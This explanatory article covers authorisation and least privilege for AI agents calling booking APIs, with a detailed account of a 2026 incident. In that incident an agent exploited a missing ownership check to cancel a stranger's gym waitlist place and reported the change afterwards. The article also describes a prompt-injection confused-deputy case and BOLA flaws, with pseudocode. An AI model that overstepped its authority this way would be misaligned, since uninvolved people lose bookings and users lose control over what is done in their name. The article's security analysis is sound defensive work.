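# Least privilege and authorisation for AI agents that use booking and reservation APIs

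## How an AI agent makes a booking through another company's software

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user. To book a gym class, a restaurant table or a flight, the agent sends requests to booking software, which often belongs to a third company that supplies it to many businesses. Authorisation means deciding, for each request, whether the sender may take that action on that record. Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. When either fails, people who don't use an agent can also be harmed. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), an Australian man's agent removed a stranger from a gym waitlist because the booking system had no safeguard against one user cancelling another's reservation.

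### The parties

Five parties are involved in such a booking. The first is the user, who wants a place in a class. The second is the agent, which has two parts: a language model, which produces text, and a runtime, an ordinary program that turns some of that text into actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that queries a calendar or runs a command on the user's computer.

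The gym, or venue, runs the class and sets rules such as how far ahead members may book. The provider, such as Mindbody, writes and operates the booking software. According to API Evangelist's *Mindbody*, the company supplies scheduling, point of sale and client management software to studios, gyms, salons and spas, and its server uses a site number sent with a request to identify the business concerned.

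The fifth party is everyone else with a booking. Their records sit in the same database as the user's, and on a waitlist the records depend on one another. Wix's *About the Waitlist API* describes software that offers an open place to waiting clients in order of registration and holds it for each of them for a set time. Deleting the first entry therefore moves up everyone behind it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) ranks the participants from most to least authority: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the services they call. Every action at the bottom of this ranking should trace back to something the user delegated. The other people on the waitlist have delegated nothing to anyone in the ranking. They have an arrangement with the gym, and may never have heard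 of the provider.

### From a sentence to a changed record

An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. Each thing a caller can ask for is an operation. In REST, a common style of API, requests go to different addresses on the server, called endpoints. According to Square's *Cancel booking*, a program cancels a booking through the payments company by sending a request to `/v2/bookings/{booking_id}/cancel`, with the booking's record identifier in place of `{booking_id}`. A record identifier is the number or string under which the database stores one booking. The scheduling company TimeTap has a similar endpoint, `/waitlist/cancel/{waitlistId}`, for taking someone off a waitlist.

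GraphQL, another widely used style, has a single endpoint, usually `/graphql`, and the body of the request names the operation. A query reads data. A mutation changes it. The provider publishes a schema that lists the operations and their arguments, and for an invented gym part of it might look like this:

```
type Query {
  classes(date: String!): [Class]
}

type Mutation {
  createReservation(classId: ID!, memberId: ID!): Reservation
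  cancelReservation(reservationId: ID!): ID
}
```

The exclamation mark means the caller must supply the argument. The cancel operation takes one identifier and returns one, like the deletion example in GraphQL's *Mutations*. Nothing in the request specifies whose reservation it is.

Suppose a member of this gym tells an agent, "Book me into Thursday's 6 pm spin class." Pirch and colleagues describe how agents of the OpenClaw type, which run on the user's own machine, handle a request. The runtime combines the user's message, the session so far, stored preferences and descriptions of the available tools into one text, and passes it to the model. The model returns a structured response naming a tool and its arguments. Here it would first need the class's identifier, so it picks the `classes` query with Thursday's date. The runtime parses that response, sends the request, and appends the server's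 answer to the text. The model processes the updated text and produces the next call, `createReservation`, with class 8841 and member 2207. The loop runs until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps.

Each request to the provider carries a credential, often a token, which is a string that represents the access someone has granted. AI booking agents commonly hold the user's own account credentials, so the provider's server may be unable to distinguish the agent's requests from the user's.

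The server should first look up the token and find that it belongs to member 2207. It should then check whether member 2207 may make this reservation, including under the gym's business rules, such as whether the class is full and whether booking has opened. Only if the reservation is allowed should the server write a new row in the database and return the reservation's number, say 51906. The model's choice of `createReservation` does not settle any of this because, as Surapani and colleagues put it, "the model proposes", and some other component has to decide.

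A single GraphQL request can contain several mutations, which the server runs one after another. GraphQL has no built-in way to undo the first if the second fails. If an agent sends one request to cancel Tuesday's class and book Thursday's, and the booking fails, the user may be left with neither class.

### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is sending a request, and authorisation determines whether that sender may perform the requested action. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the two terms separate glossary entries in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and warned that the "intruder" in a shared system may be an otherwise legitimate user.

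Suppose a server receives a `cancelReservation` call for reservation 51906 with member 2207's token. The token is valid, so authentication succeeds, but the server still has to look up who owns the reservation. The cancellation can go ahead if the owner is member 2207, but the server should refuse it if the owner is member 3310. This is an object-level check, which tests on the server whether the caller has rights over the specific record in the request. GraphQL's *Authorization* gives the example of a blog where only the author may read a draft, so the code compares the authenticated user's ID with the author's ID stored on the post. GraphQL does not supply that comparison, so the provider's developers have to write it.

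Authentication also has to identify the right party. An API key like Mindbody's identifies an application, while Mindbody's optional user tokens tie a request to a staff member or client. A server that receives only an API key can identify the program making the request but not the user it is acting for, so it can't check that user against the name on the reservation.

The provider can't simply ban callers from cancelling other people's bookings, because receptionists do this as part of their job. Square's *Bookings API Seller Scoped Permissions Launch* explains that both the business and its customer can manage a booking, but that the business has wider access to existing ones. Both use the same cancel endpoint. A receptionist and a stranger could send the same request with the same booking number, and only the receptionist's should be allowed, so the provider has to check the caller, the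 operation and the record together.

HTTP, the protocol that carries these requests, has separate codes for the two kinds of failure. A 401 response means that the request lacked valid credentials. A 403 means that the server understood the request but refused it, and that logging in again will make no difference. In an example from MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, a request to delete user 123 arrives with an access token. The server authenticates the caller but refuses the request because deleting users requires an administrator's role. The official name of 401 is "Unauthorized", although it reports a failure of authentication. Providers' own labels can be just as confusing. In a thread on Square's developer forum, *Troubleshooting Webhooks for Bookings Q2*, a programmer posted a 403 error with the category AUTHENTICATION_ERROR and the message "You are not allowed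 to read this booking."

Refusals take other forms too. Some servers send a 404, "not found", to avoid revealing that the record exists. GraphQL's *Serving over HTTP* says that a GraphQL server should send a success code whenever its response contains any data, even if the response also lists errors. An agent's runtime that checked only the status code could therefore report a booking that does not exist.

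MDN advises clients to expect that a refused request will fail again if repeated unchanged. An agent can change the request, however, because the refusal goes back to the model as text, and the model may then try different arguments or a different operation. A provider that has guarded one operation well may therefore receive a request for another.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

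Saltzer and Schroeder opened their paper with an example of an airline booking system that gives people with different jobs different powers over the same records. A reservation clerk might have authority to make and cancel reservations for people whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding agent might also have authority to print a flight's passenger list. The airline may wish to withhold that authority from the clerk so that a police request for the list reaches the right level of management.

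Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from such cases, two of which matter most here. Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An agent sent to book Thursday's class needs permission to read the timetable and create one reservation, but not to cancel anything or change the payment card. Their first reason for the rule was that it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it applies as much to an agent that has misunderstood its user as to one that an attacker has taken over.

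Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." In a booking system, the objects are individual reservations, waitlist places and customer profiles, and the accesses include booking, editing and cancelling. Saltzer and Schroeder add that the rule requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, and that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If a gym's server records at nine that a receptionist is staff and keeps relying on that record, it will still accept the receptionist's cancellations after they leave the job at noon.

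Neither principle can replace the other. An agent with access only to its user's own bookings can still cancel the wrong one, even if the server checks ownership. A token limited to booking operations does not protect other customers' reservations if the server never checks that a reservation belongs to the caller.

A confused deputy is a program that someone else leads to misuse authority it legitimately holds. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, was in a directory called SYSX and had permission to write files there so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in SYSX too. The operating system allowed the write because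 the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

Every component had worked as its programmers intended. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence on its directory, and could not specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user would then give the compiler a capability for the output file, and knowing the billing file's name would not be enough to make the compiler write to it.

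A booking server can be misused in the same way as the compiler at Tymshare. It can change every reservation in the database, since it serves every customer, and it acts on identifiers that callers supply. If it relies on its own access to cancel reservation 51906, without checking the caller's, then a caller can cancel someone else's reservation by supplying its number, just as a user at Tymshare could overwrite the billing file by supplying its name.

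The agent can also be a confused deputy. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes that request to a sub-agent that handles finance, but without the read-only limit, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Because the misused authority is the user's, the agent's side has to keep the limit attached to the task. The cancelled reservation has to be fixed in the provider's code, since the authority misused there is the provider's own.

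### Who can enforce a limit

Surapani and colleagues list at least six points at which software can stop an agent's call, from a filter beside the model to the service's own code. They find that a check closer to the record, and further from the model, can enforce a limit more strongly but has less information about the task. For a booking, the six points reduce to the agent's software and the provider's, and the credential passed between them sets a third limit.

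The user, or the company that operates the agent, controls the software around the model. That software can leave out the cancelling tool or ask for approval before each change. Written instructions to the model are weaker because, as Pirch and colleagues point out, they only guide its output and later text can override them. Even a firm limit in the surrounding software applies only to that one agent, not to another customer's agent or a person using a short script.

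The provider decides what kinds of restricted token exist, the agent's operator decides which to request, and the user decides whether to grant it. For example, Square requires a customer's application to have APPOINTMENTS_WRITE to cancel a booking. This OAuth scope (a named permission attached to a token) covers a type of operation rather than a specific booking. A restriction in a token works only if the server enforces it.

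The server belongs to the provider, so the gym can usually adjust settings such as the booking window but cannot add an ownership test to the server's code. A check on the server applies to every request, whatever software sent it. This makes it the only one of the three that can protect customers who never dealt with the agent, since the person at the top of the waitlist cannot inspect a stranger's agent or choose what token it carries.

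The server usually has no record of what the user asked the agent to do. It can still protect the person on the waitlist by comparing the caller's identity with the name on the reservation. But if the agent cancels its own user's Tuesday class by mistake, every ownership check passes, and only a narrower token or a limit in the agent's own software can stop the request.

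## The gym waitlist incident of 2026

In early 2026 an AI agent working for Andrew Bird, a gym member in Melbourne, reportedly cancelled a stranger's place on a class waitlist. Nearly everything publicly known about it comes from two accounts. Bird wrote a post on the website of his employer, Affinda, an Australian company that sells AI products. On 10 August the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) published a longer report, which drew on Bird's recollections and his messages with the agent. The ABC called him only Andrew, and Men's Fitness later identified him as Affinda's head of AI.

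### What the agent did

In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird wrote that popular classes filled up fast and he was tired of refreshing the booking page. He gave the job to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The software around the model was OpenClaw, an open-source agent program created by Peter Steinberger. It can run on models from different companies.

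The agent first found that the gym's API accepted bookings for classes that should not yet have been open. Bird wrote that the agent could book months outside the permitted window, while Jungco (2026), in *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member*, put it at several weeks.

Bird, who was fourth on the waitlist for a class, then asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent replied that the API had no authorisation checks on cancelling other people's reservations. It added, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", and reported that Bird had moved from fourth to third. It would have had to cancel two more bookings to put him first. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* is the fullest summary of the ABC's report.

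Bird told the agent to reverse the change. At 8.48 pm, it replied over WhatsApp that it could not, and that the other member would have to rejoin at the back of the queue. Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026) reports that the agent also apologised and promised to use a dry run next time, a test that shows what a request would do without carrying it out.

Bird then asked the agent to draft an email reporting the flaw to the provider, and approved it for sending. The draft explained the vulnerability, suggested fixes and compared the faulty mutations with those that worked. Bird noted in his post that he had to tell the agent to write it. Nobody seems to have contacted the person who lost the waitlist place. Gupta (2026), in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*, found no public statement from that member and no report of a formal complaint.

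### Two operations refused and one accepted

The agent tried to restore the stranger's place but failed. By its account, which The Next Web quotes, `createReservation` and `joinWaitlist` both returned 403 Forbidden when it tried to act for another member, and only `cancelReservation` lacked this authorisation check.

If that is right, the server identified the account sending the requests and checked it against the member concerned in two of the three operations. In the third, it accepted a reservation identifier without checking who owned the reservation. Security specialists call this flaw broken object-level authorisation (BOLA).

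The two refusals also make it less likely that the gym had given Bird's account a receptionist's permissions by mistake. Those permissions would have allowed the agent to cancel anyone's booking, but a receptionist can normally add members to a class too, and the agent could not add the stranger back. A missing check on cancellations fits this pattern better.

The early bookings involved a different kind of failure. `createReservation` apparently checked whose booking it was making, but the server didn't enforce the gym's limit on how far ahead members could book. An operation can therefore pass an object-level check and still break a business rule.

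The API may also have exposed other members' identifiers. The agent gave Bird the identifier of the member it had removed, a short prefix followed by 32 letters and digits, which nobody could realistically guess. If the identifier was genuine, the API had probably sent it to the agent, perhaps in a list of the people waiting. Withholding such identifiers from ordinary members would have made the stranger's booking harder to find, but the API would still have needed the ownership check.

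### How far the evidence goes

The Next Web counted dozens of outlets that picked up the story within a day, but they added commentary and very little new evidence. *Incident 1642* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists two reports: Bird's post and the ABC's story. The provider told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, so it has neither confirmed nor denied the flaw. The ABC named neither the gym nor the provider, so outside researchers cannot easily examine the software.

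The technical account therefore depends on what the agent wrote to Bird. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reproduced an ABC image of part of the conversation. The image is evidence of the agent's messages but not of the server's responses, and language models sometimes misreport the results of their actions. The provider's logs would show whether the agent's account was accurate. Bird could also have checked his position in the queue, but the reports retelling the ABC's story don't mention whether he did.

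Bird's post describes cancelling other members' reservations only as something the agent could do, although its title suggests more. It does not mention a particular person who lost a place or Bird's request to move up. Those parts of the story first appeared publicly in August, about four months later.

Bird's job has also made people suspicious. Information Age quotes the most upvoted commenter in a Reddit discussion, who took Bird's claims "with a huge grain of salt" because Bird's company sells AI. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* raises a broader suspicion that some stories of agents going too far serve as marketing, since they imply that the technology works. In the post, Bird does use the episode to argue that AI is advancing quickly and that agents are worth the permissions they need. Bird has since reportedly deleted the post without explanation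 and declined an interview with the BBC.

There are still reasons to believe Bird. He published the post months before the story attracted any attention, and the later version does not flatter him, since his own agent harmed another customer. The messages name three operations and a specific error code, which the provider could easily contradict if they were wrong. The flaw is also plausible. The cancellation probably happened much as Bird described it, but nobody outside the conversation has publicly confirmed it.

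The date is uncertain too. The AI Incident Database gives 30 April 2026, but Bird wrote about the agent in the week Anthropic announced its Mythos model, earlier in April, so the agent must have found the flaws by then. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) places the incident in August, when the ABC reported it.

A more important disagreement is whether the agent cancelled the stranger's booking before or after Bird asked to move up. The Next Web and Men's Fitness write that the agent had already cancelled it, as part of testing the system, when Bird asked. Gupta, Jungco, Cyber Daily, Axios and Fox News put the request first. That more outlets support one version means little, because both sides relied on the ABC. The agent's message, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already", fits either version, since it could describe a cancellation made an hour before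 the request or a minute after it. Comparing the times of Bird's messages with the provider's log of the cancellation would show which came first.

### Who was at fault

The security researcher Florian Roth held Bird responsible. In a post on X described by The Next Web, Roth argued that Bird had asked outright about getting to the top of the list, although the software gave members no legitimate way to do it. His argument has considerable merit. A person who is fourth on a waitlist can normally move up only when people ahead leave it, so asking software with live access to find a quicker way invites it to interfere with them. Bird also works in AI and had already had a warning. According to Cyber Daily, he became suspicious when the agent reported bookings weeks further ahead than the gym allowed.

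Bird's defenders reply that he asked a question, and the agent could have answered "no". Fox News points out that he never told the agent to remove anybody. Engadget adds that companies constantly use bookings to show what agents are for, and finds it absurd to expect customers to specify that they want a gym class without any hacking. Roth's argument also depends on the disputed order of events. If the cancellation came before Bird's request, the request cannot have caused it. Bird could then be criticised only for the milder fault of leaving the agent running with live access after it had broken one of the gym's rules.

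The case against the agent's conduct holds in either order. Its message described the reservations as other people's, so it had the information it needed to recognise the problem. Testing for this flaw requires a booking under a different account, and a careful human tester would use a second account of their own. The agent could also have just told Bird that the operation looked unprotected. Instead it made a live change to a stranger's booking without first confirming that it could reverse the change. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that this was a "textbook alignment failure", meaning that the agent pursued its goal in a way its user did not want.

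Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Tuquero a likely explanation. Developers train models to follow users' instructions, which can conflict with other expectations of an agent, such as not hacking into systems. Steinberger told Information Age that the latest models from leading laboratories usually reject this sort of behaviour, and that any agent software could have produced it, not only OpenClaw. If so, the model is partly at fault. But an agent cannot answer for its conduct as a person can, so blaming it means blaming some combination of Anthropic, OpenClaw's developers and Bird, who connected Anthropic's model to OpenClaw and gave them access to his account.

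The most damaging evidence against the provider is the pair of 403 responses. They suggest that its developers knew members should not act for one another, had written code to prevent it, and left that code out of the one operation that could take away someone's place. Any member could have done the same thing with a short script and without AI. Shafiabady similarly observed that AI did not create the vulnerability but only found it faster than a person would have.

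Leaving an operation unguarded does not authorise anyone to use it, and the provider did not choose to send the request. Bill Simpson-Young, chief executive of the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI safety organisation, told the ABC that the internet runs on software with holes in it, and that capable agents working at scale and speed break that model. On this view, the provider made an ordinary mistake that had become more dangerous because agents now look for ways around obstacles. That explains why the flaw might have gone unnoticed, but the check was still necessary.

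Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio attributed the incident to all three, telling Information Age that the user's goal was the trigger, the agent's autonomy the accelerant and the broken authorisation the vulnerability. Changing any one of them might have saved the stranger's place that evening, but only an ownership check on `cancelReservation` would also have protected the other members' reservations from every other caller. The case for that check holds whichever version of the chronology is true.

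### The official response and legal liability

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government agency responsible for cyber security, published a notice on 11 August, the day after the ABC's report. ASD (2026) relied on that report and described no investigation of its own. It classed the removal as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with the user's intention. It advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a person review their actions, particularly where other users might be affected.

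The notice recommended that companies developing online services scan software for vulnerabilities and use "appropriate authentication processes" for users. Scanning might have found the gym's flaw, but better authentication would probably have made no difference, because the agent was apparently using a valid member account and the reported failure was in authorisation.

No court has ruled on who would be liable for the lost place. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer at the firm Thomsons, told the ABC that software cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. According to The Next Web, Delaney said those who could be liable include the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and even the operator of the vulnerable system. Liability would depend on what the user had authorised, which risks people could reasonably have anticipated, and whether the conduct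 took place in trade or commerce.

Existing law on agents does not settle the question. A person who authorises a human agent is normally bound by what the agent does within that authority, but Thomsons notes in its guide that this doctrine assumes the agent is a legal person. Another law firm's guide, Mallesons' *Agentic AI*, reported in early 2026 that the firm knew of no Australian case on liability for an AI agent's acts. It advised organisations to assume they would be liable, citing a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading statements. That advice fits a company deploying an agent better than it fits a gym member using one at home.

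Criminal liability would be harder to establish. The law firm Sparke Helmore, writing about other incidents in which AI systems broke into computers, explains that causing unauthorised modification of data is an offence under section 477.2 of Australia's Criminal Code. Prosecutors must prove that a person intended it, which may be difficult when an AI system acted on its own. If the cancellation happened before Bird raised the subject, he could hardly have intended it. Even if he asked first, a question about moving up a waitlist is weak evidence that he meant to have someone removed.

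## Why a system may check booking but not cancelling

The gym's server reportedly blocked a member from booking for someone else but let the same member cancel a stranger's reservation. The cancellation flaw appears to be broken object-level authorisation (BOLA), which ranks first in a list of ten API security risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. OWASP released the final list on 7 June 2023, according to SC Media's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10*. *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* recommends considering object-level checks in "every function that accesses a data source using an ID from the user".

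OWASP's full entry, *API1:2023 Broken Object Level Authorization*, explains why the flaw is so common. A server usually doesn't fully track what the caller's app is doing, so it relies on identifiers in the request to decide which record to act on, and a caller can change those identifiers. OWASP adds that the server must check the caller's permission whether the identifiers are consecutive numbers or long random strings.

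### A missing check and a wrong one

The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of the mistakes that lead to security flaws. MITRE's *CWE-862* covers missing authorisation, where a program makes no check when someone attempts an action. CWE-863 covers incorrect authorisation, where the program makes a check "but it does not correctly perform the check", in the wording reproduced in Glexia's *CWE-862*. MITRE's *CWE-639*, filed under incorrect authorisation, covers the narrower case where one user can reach another's record by changing the identifier in a request.

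The gym's `cancelReservation` might contain no check at all. It might check only that the caller has a current membership, which every member has. Or it might compare the reservation's gym with the caller's gym, which would stop members of other gyms but not someone in the same class. In all these cases member 2207 can cancel member 3310's place and receives the same success response, so an outsider can't tell which mistake the developer made. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Broken Object Level Authorization?* attributes BOLA to code that checks whether the caller may use a function but not whether the caller has rights over the record. A developer who fixes the software by searching only for functions with no check would miss the second and third mistakes.

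The categories are blurred even in MITRE's own examples. One example of missing authorisation is a message board that verifies a user's password and then displays whichever private message the user requests by number. A program that fetches any invoice whose number arrives in a request also makes no ownership check, but MITRE lists it under CWE-639, which falls under incorrect authorisation. MITRE also notes that the relationship between BOLA and an older term, insecure direct object reference (IDOR), needs closer study. Two people could reasonably file the gym's flaw under different CWE numbers, which makes statistics on each type less reliable.

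### What a cancel request leaves out

The likeliest explanation for the gym's behaviour is a difference between the two requests. In the invented schema used earlier, `createReservation` takes a class and a member, while `cancelReservation` takes only a reservation. The code behind them might look like this:

```
createReservation(token, classId, memberId):
    caller = memberFor(token)
    if memberId != caller:
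        refuse with 403
    insert a reservation for memberId in classId

cancelReservation(token, reservationId):
    caller = memberFor(token)
    # missing: reservation = find(reservationId)
    # missing: if reservation.memberId != caller: refuse with 403
    delete reservationId
```

When the server books a class, it has to store a member's number with the new reservation. The request includes a member's number and the server can use the token to look one up, so the developer can compare the two in one line of code. Writing a function that accepts a member's number also gives the developer an obvious reason to wonder what happens if the number is someone else's.

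A cancel request doesn't include a member number, so the server must read the reservation record to find out who owns it. However, it can delete the reservation without doing so. If the developer leaves out the two lines that look up the owner and compare it with the caller, the server still identifies the caller but never uses that information. The program runs, members can still cancel their own reservations, and no error appears in any log.

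This is an inference, since the gym's code is not public, but it fits all three results the agent reported. `createReservation` and `joinWaitlist` both add a person to a reservation or waitlist, so a request to either would probably name that person. The two 403 responses also suggest that the agent could name another member, since otherwise the server would have had no other member to reject.

Some providers avoid the comparison by taking the member's number from the token instead of the booking request. Members then cannot ask to book for someone else. Cancelling may still require a reservation number from the caller, so it could be the first operation where the developer has to think about ownership. An API can therefore appear sound through every step of booking and still fail to check who owns a reservation before cancelling it.

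The same gap occurs outside gym software. GCVE's *CWE-639*, a page in a public vulnerability database, includes a 2024 flaw in Grafana, a program for displaying monitoring data. The flaw let an administrator of one organisation delete pending invitations in another. Like a waitlist place, a pending invitation belongs to someone who is not yet in and may not notice for some time that it is gone.

### Other ways to lose a check

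A developer might forget the check, and the rest of the system may not supply it, partly because developers usually write these checks by hand for each operation. GraphQL leaves the check to them, and so does OpenAPI, the standard format for describing REST APIs. *OpenAPI Specification Extended Security Scheme* (2022) points out that OpenAPI's security properties do not cover authorisation for individual objects, which leaves that protection "at the mercy of developers". A team that adds a new operation therefore has to remember to add the check to it.

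A team can forget to apply its usual permission checks to one part of a system, as happened with Weblate, a program for managing translations. GCVE's *CWE-862* records that versions before 2026.8 published news feeds of project changes without the checks that Weblate used elsewhere, so users could read private change history. Y-Security's *API Broken Object Level Authorization* (2026), a guide for security testers, treats a mix of guarded and unguarded endpoints as a sign of incomplete controls. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation, a system should check every access. MITRE's catalogue lists failure to do so as one form of missing authorisation.

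The provider may also have first written `cancelReservation` for receptionists, who need to cancel anyone's booking. An ownership check would have stopped them from doing so. When the provider later built an app for members, a developer could have reused the function and added "member" to the roles allowed to call it. MITRE warns that authorisation weaknesses may arise when developers move a single-user program into a multi-user setting, and that role-based checks may not protect users from others with the same role. This history would explain why the gym's system doesn't check cancellations. It explains less well why the system checks bookings, since receptionists also book on members' behalf, unless members had a separate booking function from the start.

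Some developers rely on identifiers that are hard to guess. The gym's apparently were, and a developer might reasonably have thought that no member would ever have another's. This approach can be reasonable. A "cancel your booking" link in an email often works without a password because only the recipient should have it, so holding the link amounts to having the right to cancel, as with Hardy's capabilities. The approach becomes unsafe when another part of the software uses the same string as an ordinary label and sends it to other people.

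A waitlist can easily expose reservation identifiers. To show a member that they are fourth in line, an app might download the whole list and count. If each entry includes its reservation identifier, every waiting member's device receives the identifiers of everyone ahead. In GraphQL the caller chooses which fields to receive, so an agent could request the identifiers even if the gym's own app never did. The cancel function depends on these identifiers being secret, but members or their agents can now get them without guessing.

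Many companies route API requests through a gateway, a server that inspects each request before passing it on. A gateway can apply different rules to different REST addresses, for instance by letting only staff send requests to `/refunds`. A GraphQL API has a single address, so a gateway that sorts requests by address applies the same rule to reading the timetable and deleting a reservation. A gateway that reads the request body can distinguish the two, but it still has no record of who owns reservation 51906, because that information is in the provider's database.

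Scopes have the same limitation. Auth0's *How Fine-Grained Authorization Solves Critical API Security Risk* describes a bank customer who replaces their account number in a web address with a friend's. The server confirms that the token is valid and has the scope for reading accounts. It then returns the friend's account, because neither check tests whether the customer may read that account.

Ordinary testing can fail to reveal that an ownership check is missing. A developer will probably test `cancelReservation` by booking a class as a test member, cancelling it, and confirming that the reservation has gone. That test passes whether or not the check exists. The flaw shows up only in a test where one member tries to cancel another's booking and the developer expects a refusal. Customers are also unlikely to expose it, because the app offers them only their own reservations to cancel.

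### How small error rates add up

Even a careful team can end up with a gap if its API is large. Take an invented provider whose API has 40 operations that need an object-level check, and suppose that each has a 2% chance of lacking it, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 have their checks is 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 45%. The chance of at least one gap is

1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.55

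so slightly more than half of such providers would have an unguarded operation somewhere. The average number of gaps would be only 0.8, and the chance of exactly one is about 36%. Of the providers with any gap, roughly two thirds would therefore have just one, surrounded by 39 operations that refuse strangers correctly.

Even if the team becomes more careful and cuts its error rate from 2% to 0.5%, there is still an 18% chance of a gap. To bring that chance below 5%, the team could forget the check only about once in every 780 operations. People rarely work that reliably when they have to remember the same step each time, which is the main argument for having shared code apply the check instead.

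The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, though. Errors may cluster because the same developer writes several operations, copies a faulty function into others, or misunderstands the rule everywhere. In the extreme case, where 2% of providers forget every check and the rest forget none, the average error rate is still 2%, but only 2% of providers have any gaps, and each of those has 40. Real systems probably lie somewhere between this case and full independence. The calculation shows how one gap can appear in mostly careful work, but it isn't an estimate for any actual provider.

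### Flaws in other booking software

The best-documented examples come from Easy!Appointments, an open-source booking program that businesses install on their own servers. In 2023, researchers at Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, tested it with a tool that uses generative AI to look for broken object-level authorisation (BOLA). *AI Tool Identifies BOLA Vulnerabilities in Easy!Appointments* (Mazon and Chen, July 2024) reports that they found 15 vulnerable API paths. They rated nine of the flaws critical, and the program's maintainer confirmed all of them.

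In Easy!Appointments, customers manage their own bookings, practitioners (whom the software calls providers) see the customers, secretaries organise the schedules of the practitioners assigned to them, and administrators can do anything. Mazon and Chen created appointment 1 from an administrator's account, then sent a request from a secretary's account to change it. The server accepted new times, a new location, a different practitioner and a different customer, although the secretary's screens offered no way to make these changes. The appointment's hash, a string that the software uses to refer to it, stayed the same, so the booking appeared unaltered.

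The same path accepted requests to read and delete anyone's appointment, and another let a low-privileged user create an appointment for any user. So Easy!Appointments at that time differed from the gym, where booking was apparently guarded. Its flaws look like the clustered kind, in which developers left the same protection out of most of the API. The researchers reported the flaws in August 2023, and the maintainer released a production version with the fixes in July 2024.

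Two years after that release, new advisories described a failure that affected only some endpoints. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-52839 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, versions before 1.6.0 correctly limited each practitioner's search results to appointments they were entitled to see. But the endpoints for storing and updating appointments checked only whether the caller had general permission to handle appointments. GitLab's *CVE-2026-52839* (2026) explains that a practitioner could insert new appointments into a colleague's schedule. Both advisories treat the filtered search as proof that the developers meant to keep practitioners' records apart.

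This case also shows that the difference between creating and cancelling does not fully explain why checks are missing. A request to store an appointment named the practitioner, so the server had everything it needed for a one-line comparison, but the developers left it out. Including the owner's identity in a request makes the check easier to think of and write, but does not guarantee that anyone will write it.

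OSV's *CVE-2026-55651* (2026) records a separate flaw in version 1.5.2, which relied on appointment hashes staying hidden. A customer search returned the hashes of other users' appointments, and a logged-in user could then use them to change or delete other practitioners' appointments. This is close to what the gym's agent described, if the gym's API did reveal the identifiers of people on the waitlist.

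The hashes were not very secret in any case. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-52837* (2026), they had 12 characters and appeared in rescheduling emails, confirmation page addresses and calendar links. Anyone who had one, for example from a forwarded email, could open the rescheduling page without logging in and read that customer's entire record. If each character was a lower-case letter or a digit, guessing a hash would be impractical, because trying all of the roughly 4.7 × 10^18 possible hashes at a thousand a second would take 150 million years.

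Carlucci, who discovered an older and cruder flaw in the same program, said that an attacker could automate requests to "loop through bookings and wipe out the whole booking database" (PortSwigger, *Unprotected API could expose names, places, times of bookings made using app*). Carlucci partly blamed the program's framework, because it left the developers to write authentication and other basic features themselves. Several thousand installations remained unpatched after the fix came out. A provider that runs its software centrally can fix every gym's system at once, but until it does, a single missing line of code exposes the customers of every gym.

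Anyone can download Easy!Appointments, run a private copy and attack it without touching a real customer's booking. Researchers cannot do that with a commercial provider's servers, and the provider may fix a flaw without announcing it. The large number of examples here from Easy!Appointments is therefore weak evidence of its quality compared with its rivals.

### How common the flaw is

Authorisation failures are among the most frequent security flaws in published figures, although none of these figures shows how many booking APIs have one. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks broken access control first. Contributors supplied data on more than 2.8 million applications, and on average 3.73% of those tested had at least one of the category's 40 weaknesses.

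That percentage is a poor guide to how common BOLA is. The category includes many other flaws, which makes the figure too high. But OWASP says its data are largely limited to what companies can test for automatically, and an automatic scanner often cannot determine that reservation 51906 belongs to somebody else. The true rate for APIs that handle many customers' records could be considerably higher.

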